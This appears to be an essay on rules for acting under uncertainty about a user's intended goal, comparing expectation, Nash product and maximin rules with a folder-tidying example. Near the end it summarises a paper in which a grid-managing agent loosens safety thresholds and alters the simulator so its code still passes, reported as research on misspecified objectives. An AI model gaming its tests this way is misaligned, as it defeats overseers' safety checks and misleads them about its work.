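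We can try their three candidate defaults on the folder table. If the default is doing nothing, the rule chooses Archive. Another default takes the lowest score that any of the three plans gets under each reading, which is 4 under R1, 1 under R2 and 2 under R3. Delete and Label then each have zero gain under at least one reading, so Archive is the best single plan. But under this default, an assistant that can randomise does slightly better by choosing Archive with 80% probability and Delete with 20%.

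The third candidate, the lottery over each reading's favourite plan, has expected scores of 8.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and no single plan does that well under all three readings. Mixing plans barely helps, because R1 and R3 are directly opposed in this table, so any mixture that beats the lottery under one does worse than it under the other. Every permitted mixture therefore has a product of zero, and they all tie under the rule. The lottery works better as a default when some compromise beats it under every reading.

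A badly placed default can even make the Nash rule choose the plan that a very improbable reading favours. Suppose an actor is 99% sure of one reading and has two plans, which score $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Measured from $(0, 0)$, the rule gives the first plan a probability of 0.99. If the default is $(-100, 0)$ instead, switching from the first plan to the second lowers the gain under the probable reading from 101 to 100 and raises the gain under the other from 0 to 1. The rule then chooses the second plan with probability 1, which follows from a general condition that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive.

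Doing nothing is often the easiest default to defend, but it can be ambiguous. If a script is due to purge the folder tonight, the default could be the folder as it is now or the folder after the purge, and the audit reading is in a much weaker position in the second case. In the comments on *When Goodharting is optimal*, the post's author calls default states "somewhat tricky and often subjective to define".

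### Range or variance

If comparable units are not available, the actor can rescale the scores so that some statistic of them is equal for every reading. *When Goodharting is optimal* argues that a machine that averages over many candidate reward functions will otherwise put most of its effort into the ones that are easy to score highly on. Rescaling prevents this, although the post adds that every standard method introduces small distortions.

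A simple method divides each reward by what a policy suited to it can achieve. *MORAL* (2022) describes a system that learns several reward functions from demonstrations, then asks people about their preferences to learn how to weigh them. The system divides each function by the size of the average return that its own expert policy achieves. Without this step, one answer from a person could rule out a large part of the possible weights just because one reward's numbers were large. The method depends on where each reward's zero is set. Adding 90 points to every score under R1 would raise the best plan's score from 10 to 100, and the differences between plans would be ten times smaller after the division.

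The range and variance of a reading's scores do not depend on where its zero is set. Range normalisation gives each reading's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Variance normalisation gives every reading's scores the same variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean. If the assistant applies either method to the three folder plans and then takes the credence-weighted average, it chooses Archive. The averages are 0.60, 0.65 (Archive) and 0.33 with range normalisation, and 0.20, 0.29 (Archive) and −0.49 with variance normalisation and the mean set to zero. With units imposed in either way, the expectation rule agrees with the Nash product rule on this table.

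MacAskill and colleagues argue for normalising by variance. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, and they think range normalisation fails to achieve this because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the second theory as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so Sophie must not lie. It would give the same exaggerated influence over the folder to an audit reading on which any missing record is a total failure and everything else is fine.

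They also give a geometrical argument for equalizing variance. It treats each theory as a point in a space with one axis for each option. Theories that score all options equally have no influence on the choice, and they all lie on one diagonal line. A theory's distance from that line then measures its influence. With ordinary distance, giving every theory the same influence means giving every theory the same variance. But if distance means the largest difference along any one axis, it means giving every theory the same range, so the argument supports variance only for someone who already accepts the ordinary measure.

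Range also has the advantage of being unaffected by clones, meaning extra copies of an option. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a blog post that checks five normalisation methods against a list of desirable properties, finds that range is the only one of the five with this property. In the folder example, variance normalisation makes Delete the winner if the assistant lists Archive three times, with three different names for the subfolder. The post notes that clones are less of a worry if the options carry weights, since the copies can then share one weight.

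Readings may not deserve an equal say. MacAskill and colleagues report the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and that some theories have higher stakes. The objection seems even stronger for readings of one speaker's request. A failed audit might harm the manager far more than a full disk, and scaling both readings to equal variance would hide that difference. In such cases it is better to look for real units. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest that people could supply a common scale, either by giving values directly or by saying what they would do when unsure. The assistant could ask how many hours of work a tidy disk and a clean audit would each be worth, and use hours as the unit.

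There is also the question of which options to include. Normalising within each decision separately makes every decision equally important to every theory, and it can lead to circular choices. Take credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in three theories that rank options A, B and C as follows:

- 0.4: C, then B, then A;
- 0.3: A, then C, then B;
- 0.3: B, then A, then C.

When only two options are available, each theory has a single difference to normalise, and normalising makes these differences equal. The choice therefore depends only on which option has more credence behind it. This can produce a cycle, in which B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise across all the decisions a person might face. They admit that this is much harder to apply, and say that they are describing the correct choice rather than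 a procedure for making it.

### Options that nobody would choose

Any method that takes its units from the available options can change its answer when someone adds a bad option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who is choosing which of four projects to fund. He is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Project | All species | Humans only |
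|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

The migraine project is worse than cash transfers under both theories, so adding it to the options should not change which project wins. It does change the winner when the theories get equal credence and scores are normalised by range. Without the migraine project, disease eradication wins with an average of 0.70, against 0.50 for each of the other two projects. Adding it widens the range under the all-species theory from 10 to 70, which shrinks the normalised differences between the other projects under that theory to a seventh of their former size. Cash transfers then beat disease eradication by 0.929 to 0.914. Variance normalisation produces the same switch.

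The Nash product rule also changes its choice if its default combines the lowest available score under each theory. Without the migraine project, the default is $(10, 0)$, and the rule chooses disease eradication because only that option has a positive gain under both theories. Adding the project changes the default to $(-50, 0)$, and the rule then chooses cash transfers because their gains multiply to 600, compared with 585 for disease eradication.

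Ecoffet and Lehman found the effect in agents trained on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. Adding a "doomsday" action, which neither of the agent's two moral theories ever favoured, often changed the choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. Doomsday scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the rival theory, so it widened the range of utilitarian scores much more. If we normalise the variance within a single choice with five people on the track, adding doomsday raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 50% to about 89%.

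Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose repairing both approaches by computing the spread, or the default, from the Pareto frontier alone. This removes the migraine project and doomsday, but not every bad option. Suppose the assistant could also wipe the folder and its backup, for a score of 11 under R1 and −50 under the other two readings. No plan scores higher under R1, so wiping is on the frontier. It stretches the ranges of R2 and R3 so much that range normalisation switches from Archive to Delete, although wiping comes third. A Nash product measured from the lowest scores on the frontier also puts Delete ahead of Archive. The Nash product still selects Archive when measured from doing nothing, which is a good reason to prefer a default that does not depend on the list of options.

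### Ranks instead of scores

An actor can avoid units by using only each reading's ranking of the plans. The Borda count, a voting method, gives each option one point for every option ranked below it. If the assistant weights these points by credence, Delete gets 1.2, Archive 1.3 and Label 0.5.

Ranks discard the size of every difference. If Archive's score under R1 fell from 7 to 4.1, it would still rank second there and still win, even though it would serve the most probable reading barely better than Label does. The expectation and Nash product rules would both choose Delete. Adding a bad option can also still change the winner under ranks. If we add a sloppy version of Delete that scores slightly lower than Delete under every reading, the Borda count gives Delete 2.2 points and Archive 1.7, so Delete beats Archive.

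Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, study how to choose one policy for several people whose reward functions have no common unit. They represent each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action, so the possible policies fill a solid shape. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume that the person likes less, rather than a count of listed options. A Borda count adds up these fractions. Another rule makes the lowest fraction as high as possible, which is maximin without units. They prove that some policy always ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the volume for everyone.

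In their simulation, an inspector could visit only one of five warehouses at a time, and each of five people cared about a different one. Each person's penalties were on a different random scale. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Maximising the sum of rewards gave 0.44 and ordinary maximin 0.29, while both rank-based rules gave about 0.02. But the random scales were meaningless by design, so rules that used them were bound to do badly. If one person's losses really had been ten times larger, ignoring the scales would have been a mistake.

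Volume ranks can also obscure the difference between a catastrophe and a merely poor result. Alamdari and colleagues show that, for each person, policies cluster around one level of return and become rarer on either side. An improvement near that level overtakes many policies and raises the rank a lot. Where very few policies are as bad as a catastrophe, improving from a catastrophe to a poor result overtakes hardly any, so the rank barely changes.

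## Which rules accept an improvement that harms no reading?

A Pareto improvement makes a plan better under at least one reading of the manager's goal and worse under none. This holds in any units, so checking it doesn't require a common scale across readings. A rule that doesn't prefer the improved plan can give up the gain without any benefit under another reading. The maximin rule often fails to prefer the improved plan, and the expectation and Nash product rules fail to do so in special cases.

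### Weak and strong efficiency

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes on planning for the worst case over many steps, uses two standards of efficiency. One plan dominates another if switching to it is a Pareto improvement, and strictly dominates it if the switch raises the score under every reading. A plan is strongly efficient, or on the Pareto frontier, if no available plan dominates it, and weakly efficient if no available plan strictly dominates it. Weak efficiency is easy to achieve, because any plan with the best available score under a single reading is weakly efficient, however badly it does under the others.

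Suppose the assistant thinks of a fourth plan for the folder, Label-plus, which labels every file and also deletes the temporary files that a crashed program left behind. This raises the gain under R1 from 4 to 6 and leaves the gains under the other two readings at 4.

| Rule | Label (4, 4, 4) | Label-plus (6, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Nash product | 4.00 | 5.10 |
| Maximin | 4 | 4 |

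Label-plus dominates Label but does not strictly dominate it, so Label is now only weakly efficient. From the full list of plans, the expectation rule still picks Delete and the Nash product rule still picks Archive. Neither rule would ever pick Label over Label-plus, but the maximin rule might.

### Gains that maximin ignores

The maximin rule allows the improvement but does not favor it. Grand-Clément proves that every plan with the highest worst-case score is weakly efficient and that, under a mild technical condition, at least one of them is strongly efficient. A maximin planner can therefore choose Label-plus, but its choice may depend on which plan its search finds first.

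The size of the gain makes no difference. No plan in the folder example scores above 4 under R3, so no plan can have a lowest score above 4. A plan that scored 400 under R1, 300 under R2 and 4 under R3 would still only tie with Label. This matters more for a capable agent, which could find many more such improvements. If one reading is so hard to satisfy that it has the lowest score under every plan, the agent ranks all its plans by that reading alone.

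An improvement that harms no reading can leave a plan's maximin score unchanged because a plan's lowest score is also its average under the least favourable set of weights, as Grand-Clément points out. For Label-plus, that set gives R1 zero weight, so a gain under R1 doesn't raise the maximin score.

In practice, few improvements harm no reading at all. If deleting the temporary files delays the labelling slightly and lowers the score under R3 to 3.99, the maximin rule is no longer indifferent to the deletion but rejects it, even though the assistant would lose 0.01 points under an improbable reading and gain 2 points under the most probable one.

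However, a change that harms no listed reading may still harm one that was left off the list. If the manager also wanted a technician to find out why the program crashed, deleting the temporary files would destroy evidence. An agent that makes every apparently harmless improvement will run into such omissions more often than one that leaves things alone. But a maximin planner doesn't reliably leave things alone, because it is indifferent between deleting the files and keeping them.

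### Repairs and their costs

Leximin is the most direct repair. It compares the lowest scores of two plans, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on until two scores differ. In increasing order, Label scores 4, 4, 4 and Label-plus scores 4, 4, 6, so leximin prefers Label-plus at the third comparison. It always prefers a dominating plan, because raising at least one score without lowering any raises at least one entry in the ordered list and lowers none.

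Leximin needs no credences, but unlike maximin, it can change its choice when a reading is listed twice. Take two readings and two plans that score $(4, 9)$ and $(8, 4)$. Both plans have a lowest score of 4, so leximin compares the next scores and picks the first plan, because 9 is more than 8. If the actor lists the first reading twice, the ordered scores become 4, 4, 9 and 4, 8, 8, and leximin picks the second plan. Leximin has to be sensitive to duplicates in order to avoid the conclusion of Gustafsson's argument about duplicate states, that $(2, 1, 1)$ is as good as $(2, 2, 1)$. It also remains extremely cautious, because it would still reject the version of Label-plus that scores 3.99 under R3.

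Another repair is to add a small multiple of the average to the lowest score, which some designs for low-impact machines also do. The rule then maximises

$$\min_i g_i(a) + \varepsilon \sum_i p_i\, g_i(a),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If every reading has some credence, a dominating plan has a higher average and a lowest score that is no worse, so it always wins. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, Label gets 4.04 and Label-plus 4.052. Even the version that scores 3.99 under R3 narrowly beats Label, with 4.042.

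The trouble is that $\varepsilon$ lets the actor trade the lowest score for a higher average. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it will give up one point of the lowest score for more than 100 points of average. This doesn't happen in the folder example, where Label-plus stays ahead of Archive until $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1.25. But a plan that scored $(1000, 3, 3)$ would have an average of 601.2 and a total of about 9.01, so it would easily beat Label-plus despite its lower worst case. A small enough $\varepsilon$ always prevents this for a known, finite list of plans, but an agent that keeps discovering new plans can't be sure its $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

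A third approach keeps the worst-case guarantee by optimising twice. Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, showed that standard worst-case optimisation can produce dominated solutions, and proposed methods for detecting and avoiding them. They worked on linear problems with a set of possible scenarios for the unknown numbers. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that one can treat each scenario as a separate objective, so a scenario can represent a reading of the goal.

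The method first finds the best achievable worst-case score. Among the plans that achieve it, the method then chooses the one that does best in some scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set. For a list of readings, an interior scenario is a weighted average in which every reading has a positive weight. In the folder example, the worst-case optima are Label, Label-plus and any mixture of the two. Of these, Label-plus has the highest average for any positive weights. If the second step scored plans by R3 alone, which is a corner of the set and not an interior point, the tie would remain.

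The same idea gives a test for a plan the actor already has. Adelhütte, Biefel and colleagues (2021), in *Pareto Robust Optimization on Euclidean Vector Spaces*, prove a general version for problems in which scores depend linearly on the uncertain numbers, apart from a constant. The actor looks for the plan with the highest score at an interior scenario, among those that do at least as well as the current plan in every scenario. If no such plan scores higher there than the current one, the current plan is efficient. Otherwise, the plan found dominates the current one and is itself efficient, so the actor need not repeat the search.

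In their example, a logistics company can build five hubs and earns rewards for shipping goods between them. In the worst case, all rewards are equal and any five hubs earn 25. But two particular hubs may earn more, so a company that includes both is still guaranteed 25 and can earn as much as 30. A planner that considers only the worst case has no reason to include them.

Iancu and Trichakis ran numerical experiments on investment portfolios, inventory management and project management. They report that efficient solutions had a significant potential upside over those from classical worst-case methods. The extra optimisation problems have the same complexity as the original, so the added computation is limited. This seems to me the best repair for someone already committed to maximin, because it gives up none of the guarantee. But it still gives the guarantee absolute priority, so it would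 also reject the version of Label-plus that scores 3.99 under R3.

Optimising twice can still leave a dominated plan when the actor will learn something before finishing. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from radiation therapy. Each of two parts of a tumour needs a dose between 50 and 60, and a test halfway through treatment will show how much each needs. The doctor gives both parts the same dose, 20 to 40 before the test and 20 to 40 after it. The total should be as low as possible because healthy tissue absorbs part of it.

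If the doctor fixes both doses in advance, they must add up to 60, and no such split dominates another because the total is always 60. But the doctor can adjust the second dose:

| Doses the two parts need | Total if the first dose is 25 | Total if the first dose is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 55 |

A first dose of 35 commits the doctor to a total of at least 55, since the second dose cannot be below 20. A first dose of 25 is never worse and sometimes better, but we can't see this by comparing fixed plans. In a numerical study of where to place facilities, Bertsimas and colleagues found that solutions chosen to account for later adjustments could do substantially better outside the worst case than solutions that were efficient only as fixed plans. An assistant that expects to hear from the manager halfway through should likewise compare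 policies that specify what it would do after each possible answer.

### Zero credences and zero products

The expectation rule ignores any gain under a reading with a credence of zero. If the assistant completely rules out the audit reading, R3, a plan that scores $(4, 4, 4)$ ties with one that scores $(4, 4, -50)$. Both plans serve the manager equally well if the assistant is right to be certain, but the first also protects the manager if the assistant is wrong. As with maximin, a second optimisation fixes this. Among the plans tied for the highest average, the assistant can choose the one with the highest average when every reading is given a positive weight.

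The Nash product rule has a similar gap. Any positive gain raised to the power of zero is 1, so the rule would be indifferent between gains of 4 and 0.1 under R3. It would still rule out the plan that scores −50 as long as R3 stays on the list, because that plan falls below the default.

The Nash product rule can fail more seriously even when every credence is positive. Suppose the folder already holds a perfect record, so that no plan can do better than the default under R3. Every permitted plan then has a gain of zero under R3, so every product is zero. A plan with gains of $(6, 4, 0)$ ties with doing nothing, although it is better under two readings and no worse under the third. Maximin also ties them, because the lowest gain is zero for both. The expectation rule ranks the plan above doing nothing, by 4.8 to 0, and so does leximin.

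The simplest fix is to leave R3 out of the product but still require that no plan fall below the default under R3. This always works if the actor can randomise. For each remaining reading, some permitted plan brings a gain, and a mixture of these plans brings a gain under every remaining reading. The largest product is then positive, and the plan that achieves it is strongly efficient.

Without randomisation, the products can all be zero even when each reading would gain from some plan. Suppose the credences are 0.4 and 0.6, and the only plans are doing nothing, one with gains of $(8, 0)$ and one with gains of $(0, 3)$. All three products are zero. The actor could add a small constant to every gain before multiplying, which amounts to lowering the default, but the answer depends on the constant. Adding 1 gives the last two plans products of about 2.41 and 2.30, so the plan with the gain of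 8 wins. Adding 0.1 gives about 0.58 and 0.78, so the plan with the gain of 3 wins.

Alternatively, the actor could first maximise the total credence of the readings that gain anything, and then multiply only those gains. This selects $(0, 3)$, but it would also select $(0, 0.001)$ over $(8, 0)$. Both repairs rank a harmless improvement above doing nothing, but neither gives a convincing way to choose between improvements.

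### Efficient plans that no weights select

If every weight is positive, the plan with the highest weighted sum is always strongly efficient. Suppose plan $b$ dominates plan $a$. The difference between their sums is

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl(g_i(b) - g_i(a)\bigr),$$

in which no term is negative and at least one is positive. So $a$ cannot have the highest sum.

The converse can fail when the actor must choose a single plan. Suppose there are two readings and three plans, which score $(10, 0)$, $(4, 4)$ and $(0, 10)$. No plan dominates another, so all three are strongly efficient. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their weighted sums are $10w$, 4 and $10(1-w)$. At least one of the outer plans always gets 5 or more, so no weights select the middle plan. The maximin rule selects it, and so does the Nash product rule with gains measured from zero, as long as both readings have positive credence.

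If the actor can toss a coin to choose between the outer plans, the expected scores are $(5, 5)$. This dominates $(4, 4)$, so the middle plan is no longer efficient, and a weighted sum can select every plan that is. Critch and Russell's result that, for each policy on the frontier, some weights select it also relies on an agent that can randomise. Grand-Clément proves that these weights can all be positive if the readings differ only in how they score outcomes. The agent can reach any point on the frontier with a policy that depends only on the current situation.

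Randomising is not always acceptable, however. Grand-Clément gives the example of medical treatment, where it may be hard to explain to practitioners why part of the decision is random. In such cases the middle plan remains a real option, but the expectation rule would never choose it. The rule still picks an efficient plan, but someone who wants a compromise under both readings will need another rule.

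A minimum with adjustable units can reach such compromises. If a strongly efficient plan has a positive gain under every reading, dividing each reading's gains by that plan's gain gives it a lowest score of 1. Any plan with a higher lowest score would strictly dominate it, so it comes first or ties for first. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for Pareto efficiency in robust multiobjective optimization* (2013) gives a similar pair of conditions for problems with several uncertain objectives. The sufficient condition is that a solution is optimal for a function that improves whenever any one score improves and none gets worse. The necessary condition is weaker, requiring only a function that improves when all the scores improve together. A weighted sum with positive weights is a function of the first kind, while the minimum is only of the second, so the minimum reaches more of the efficient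 plans but can also select wasteful ones.

This choice also affects how engineers can train a machine. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, usually uses a single reward function. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that one reward function can reproduce a rule's ranking of all policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. They compare this result to Harsanyi's theorem about combining the preferences of a group. No single reward can therefore express maximin, unless one reading has the lowest score under every policy. A single reward also can't express the Nash product wherever its ranking differs from that of every weighted sum.

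Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking to match because a machine in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. If only the best policy had to match, the limitation would be much weaker, because for any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation, some reward function makes it optimal. But the designer would already have to know that policy to write the reward.

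## What happens when one reading is extreme, improbable or missing?

The readings in the folder table are all plausible, and every gain in the table is between 1 and 10. A longer list might include a reading under which any change does harm, or one that is almost certainly wrong but would give some action a huge gain if it were right. The list might also leave out what the manager really wanted.

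### A reading that opposes every plan

Suppose the assistant gives 1% credence to a fourth reading, R4, "leave this folder alone", because the manager may have meant a different folder. Under R4, Delete scores −50, Archive −5, Label −1 and doing nothing 0. The credences in R1, R2 and R3 shrink to 0.594, 0.297 and 0.099 to make room. The averages become

- Delete: $0.99\times6.5 - 0.01\times50 \approx 5.94$
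- Archive: $0.99\times6.0 - 0.01\times5 = 5.89$
- Label: $0.99\times4.0 - 0.01\times1 = 3.95$

The expectation rule still narrowly picks Delete. Archive has the higher average once Delete's loss under R4 exceeds 54.5, and at a loss of 1,000 Delete's average falls to about −3.6.

The maximin rule selects doing nothing, because every other plan has a lowest score below zero. The Nash product rule also selects doing nothing if that is its default, because it excludes any plan that falls below the default under some reading. A loss under a single reading is therefore enough to rule out a plan, however small the loss. Both rules would select doing nothing even if every other plan scored −0.001 under R4 and the credence in R4 were one in a billion. Choosing at random between acting and doing nothing doesn't avoid this, since any chance of acting has a negative expected score under R4.

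Sometimes a veto is right. If R4 meant that a court had ordered the manager to preserve the folder as evidence, a 1% credence in it would be a good reason to leave the folder alone until the manager confirmed. But the two rules would treat R4 the same way if it meant only that the manager mildly preferred the old file names.

Changing the default can remove the veto from the Nash product rule. If the default is the lowest available score under each reading, it is 0 under R1, R2 and R3 and −50 under R4. Archive then has a product of 5.93 and Label 4.10, while Delete and doing nothing have products of zero, so Archive is the best single plan. The veto disappears only because Delete is so harmful under R4, and it seems perverse that the presence of a terrible plan should allow the assistant to carry out a mildly harmful one.

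Maximin has a more general problem when a list contains a reading $v$ and its exact opposite, $-v$. If doing nothing scores zero under both, the lower of a plan's two scores is

$$\min\{v(a),\,-v(a)\} = -|v(a)|,$$

which is never above zero. Suppose one reading rewards having fewer files and another rewards having more. Any plan that changes the number of files then has a negative lowest score. Label survives because it leaves the number alone, but a list that contained every possible scoring function would include an opposite for every effect a plan could have. Maximin could then do nothing that any reading on the list registers. Under the expectation rule, the two opposites partly cancel. With credences $p$ and $q$, they contribute $(p-q)\,v(a)$ to the average, so the more probable one still has some influence.

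Maximin can favor doing nothing even when the readings aren't exact opposites. A plan's lowest score can't exceed any weighted average of its scores, so if one set of weights gives every plan an average of zero or less, no plan can beat doing nothing, which scores zero. A softened minimum would heavily penalize a plan for a low score on one reading instead of ruling it out.

### A tiny credence in an enormous payoff

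The next example leaves out R4, and the folder contains medical data. The assistant thinks of a new plan, Share, which prepares the data for release to other hospitals and does little tidying. The assistant gives 1% credence to a reading, R5, on which the manager wants this. Share scores 10,000 under R5 and 1 under each of the other readings. The old plans each score 5 under R5.

| Rule | Delete | Archive | Label | Share |
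|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 101.0 |
| Nash product | 4.3 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The expectation rule picks Share, even though the assistant is 99% sure that Share is nearly useless. This is fanaticism, in which a very improbable reading decides the choice because its stakes are enormous. Maximin picks Label no matter how high Share scores under R5.

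The Nash product rule picks Archive because it raises the 10,000 to the power of 0.01, which gives only about 1.1. Share would have to score about $10^{76}$ under R5 to beat Archive. If the assistant can randomise, the rule gives Share a probability of about 1.2% and Archive the rest, so R5's influence is close to its credence.

There is a general reason for this restraint. Let $a$ be the mixture that the Nash product rule chooses and $b$ any other permitted plan. Moving a small probability $t$ from $a$ to $b$ changes the logarithm of the product by about

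$$t\left(\sum_i p_i\,\frac{g_i(b)}{g_i(a)} - 1\right).$$

This can't be positive, or $a$ would not be the best choice. No term in the sum is negative, so each term is at most 1, which means that

$$g_i(a) \ge p_i\, g_i(b).$$

If a reading has 60% credence, the chosen option always achieves at least 60% of the best permitted gain under that reading, however large the stakes are under the others.

But these are shares of the gain over the default, so fanaticism is still possible if the default is bad enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens, starting with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time, so even a very small credence in their suffering dominates an average. Heiyau therefore devotes almost all her time, money and energy to helping insects, even though she believes this is almost certainly worthless.

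Take two plans, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and suppose that $a_1$ is better under a probable reading and $a_2$ under an improbable one. If the only options are these plans and mixtures of them, the Nash product rule chooses $a_2$ outright when

$$\frac{p_2}{p_1} > \frac{g_1(a_1)-g_1(a_2)}{g_1(a_2)} \times \frac{g_2(a_2)}{g_2(a_2)-g_2(a_1)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the gain lost under the probable reading by switching to $a_2$, divided by the gain that remains. The second is 1 if $a_1$ brings no gain under the improbable reading, and greater than 1 if it brings some. With credences of 99% and 1%, the left side is about 0.0101. The rule therefore selects $a_2$ only if the loss under the probable reading is no more than about 1% of the remaining gain.

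If the default is doing nothing, Heiyau's project gives up nearly all the good she could do according to the theory she believes, so the condition fails by a wide margin. The condition holds if the default is so terrible under that theory that both plans look almost equally good by comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet the condition, because it is unclear what the default should be.

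Adding an unrelated task to the folder example shows the problem. Suppose the assistant will also finish another job, worth 1,000 points under every reading, and measures its gains relative to doing no work at all. Archive's gains are then 1,007, 1,005, 1,003 and 1,005, while Share's are 1,001 under the first three readings and 11,000 under R5. Share's product is about 1,025 and Archive's about 1,006, so the Nash product rule now picks Share, as the expectation rule did.

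### The costs of avoiding fanaticism

It isn't obvious that a rule should avoid fanaticism altogether. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that someone almost certain that only results matter morally may be right to refuse to kill one person for a slightly greater good, because of their small remaining doubt.

In a more general argument, someone exchanges a sure gain of 6 points for a 99.9% chance of a gain a thousand times as large. They then repeat the exchange, each time multiplying the possible gain by a thousand and the chance of getting it by 0.999. Every exchange looks attractive, but after 14,000 of them the chance of gaining anything is less than one in a million.

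*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that any theory of choice has unwelcome implications for such a sequence of exchanges. A theory is reckless if it implies that we should accept every exchange, and so give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something enormous. It is timid if it implies that we should refuse an exchange somewhere, and so turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory can avoid both only by rejecting transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one must also beat everything that the second one beats.

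Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, adds that avoiding fanaticism can make a ranking absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. It can also make the ranking depend on remote events that the choice can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. The Nash product rule shows the same kind of dependence on a small scale when an unrelated job moves it from Archive to Share.

All three rules favor reckless gambles when the uncertainty is about a plan's results. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 100 million under every reading, and otherwise scores zero. Its expected score is 100 under each reading, so every rule ranks it above the original plans.

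### When the intended reading is missing

Suppose the manager also wants links from other documents to this folder to keep working, and the assistant hasn't thought of this. R1, R2 and R3 each give the same score to two plans that differ only in whether they break the links. All three rules rank plans only by their scores under the listed readings, so they rank these two plans equally. If breaking the links saves a little work and this raises the scores under all three readings, every rule ranks the plan that breaks them higher.

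Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that such an omission can be arbitrarily costly. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy reward that mentions only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. The main assumptions are:

- The person's utility is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is continuous and rises with every attribute.
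- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy reward is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go, or increases it without limit.

If the robot settles in a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources on an attribute that earns reward.

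The final state may still be acceptable, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every utility level $u$, the possible states that give the person at least $u$ must form a compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own edges. Roughly, moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. By the theorem, this condition holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can lead to arbitrarily low utility. That is, for any $u$ and any attribute the proxy omits, optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility down to $u$ or below if that attribute can fall low enough.

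Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states worth at least $u$, one has the highest proxy reward. From that state, the robot can slightly lower an unmentioned attribute, provided the attribute isn't already at its lowest value, and raise a mentioned one. The new state earns more proxy reward than any state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$. A robot that keeps increasing its proxy reward will eventually pass this point.

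Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. In their simulation, utility rose at first and then fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy included. If no score can go below zero, the best outcome is a score of 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement results in about 7.07 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1.

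The argument extends to a list of readings. Suppose the score under each listed reading depends only on the mentioned attributes and rises when they all rise. If a plan leaves an unmentioned attribute above its lowest value, another plan could lower that attribute and use the freed resources to raise every mentioned attribute a little, which would improve the score under every listed reading. The expectation rule and maximin would therefore never choose the original plan, and neither would the Nash product rule whenever some plan brings a gain under every reading.

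An omission causes a large loss only if the unmentioned attribute can fall a long way and the agent can push it that far. The theorem does not imply that every omission is disastrous. Broken links can do the manager only limited harm, and an assistant that stops after an hour may do more good than harm.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance, though designers can usually patch any single one by adding the missing concern once someone notices it. In the paper's example, an agent manages the software of an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

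Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information an objective must contain about what its designer wants if a highly capable agent is to pursue it safely. The bound is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and $1/p$, where $p$ is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aims for. A short list of readings contains little information, so it could easily fall below the bound. But the size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers. If $p$ is one in a million, optimising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01 and the safety threshold is 0.5, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. They expect far larger figures for the grid agent, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes.

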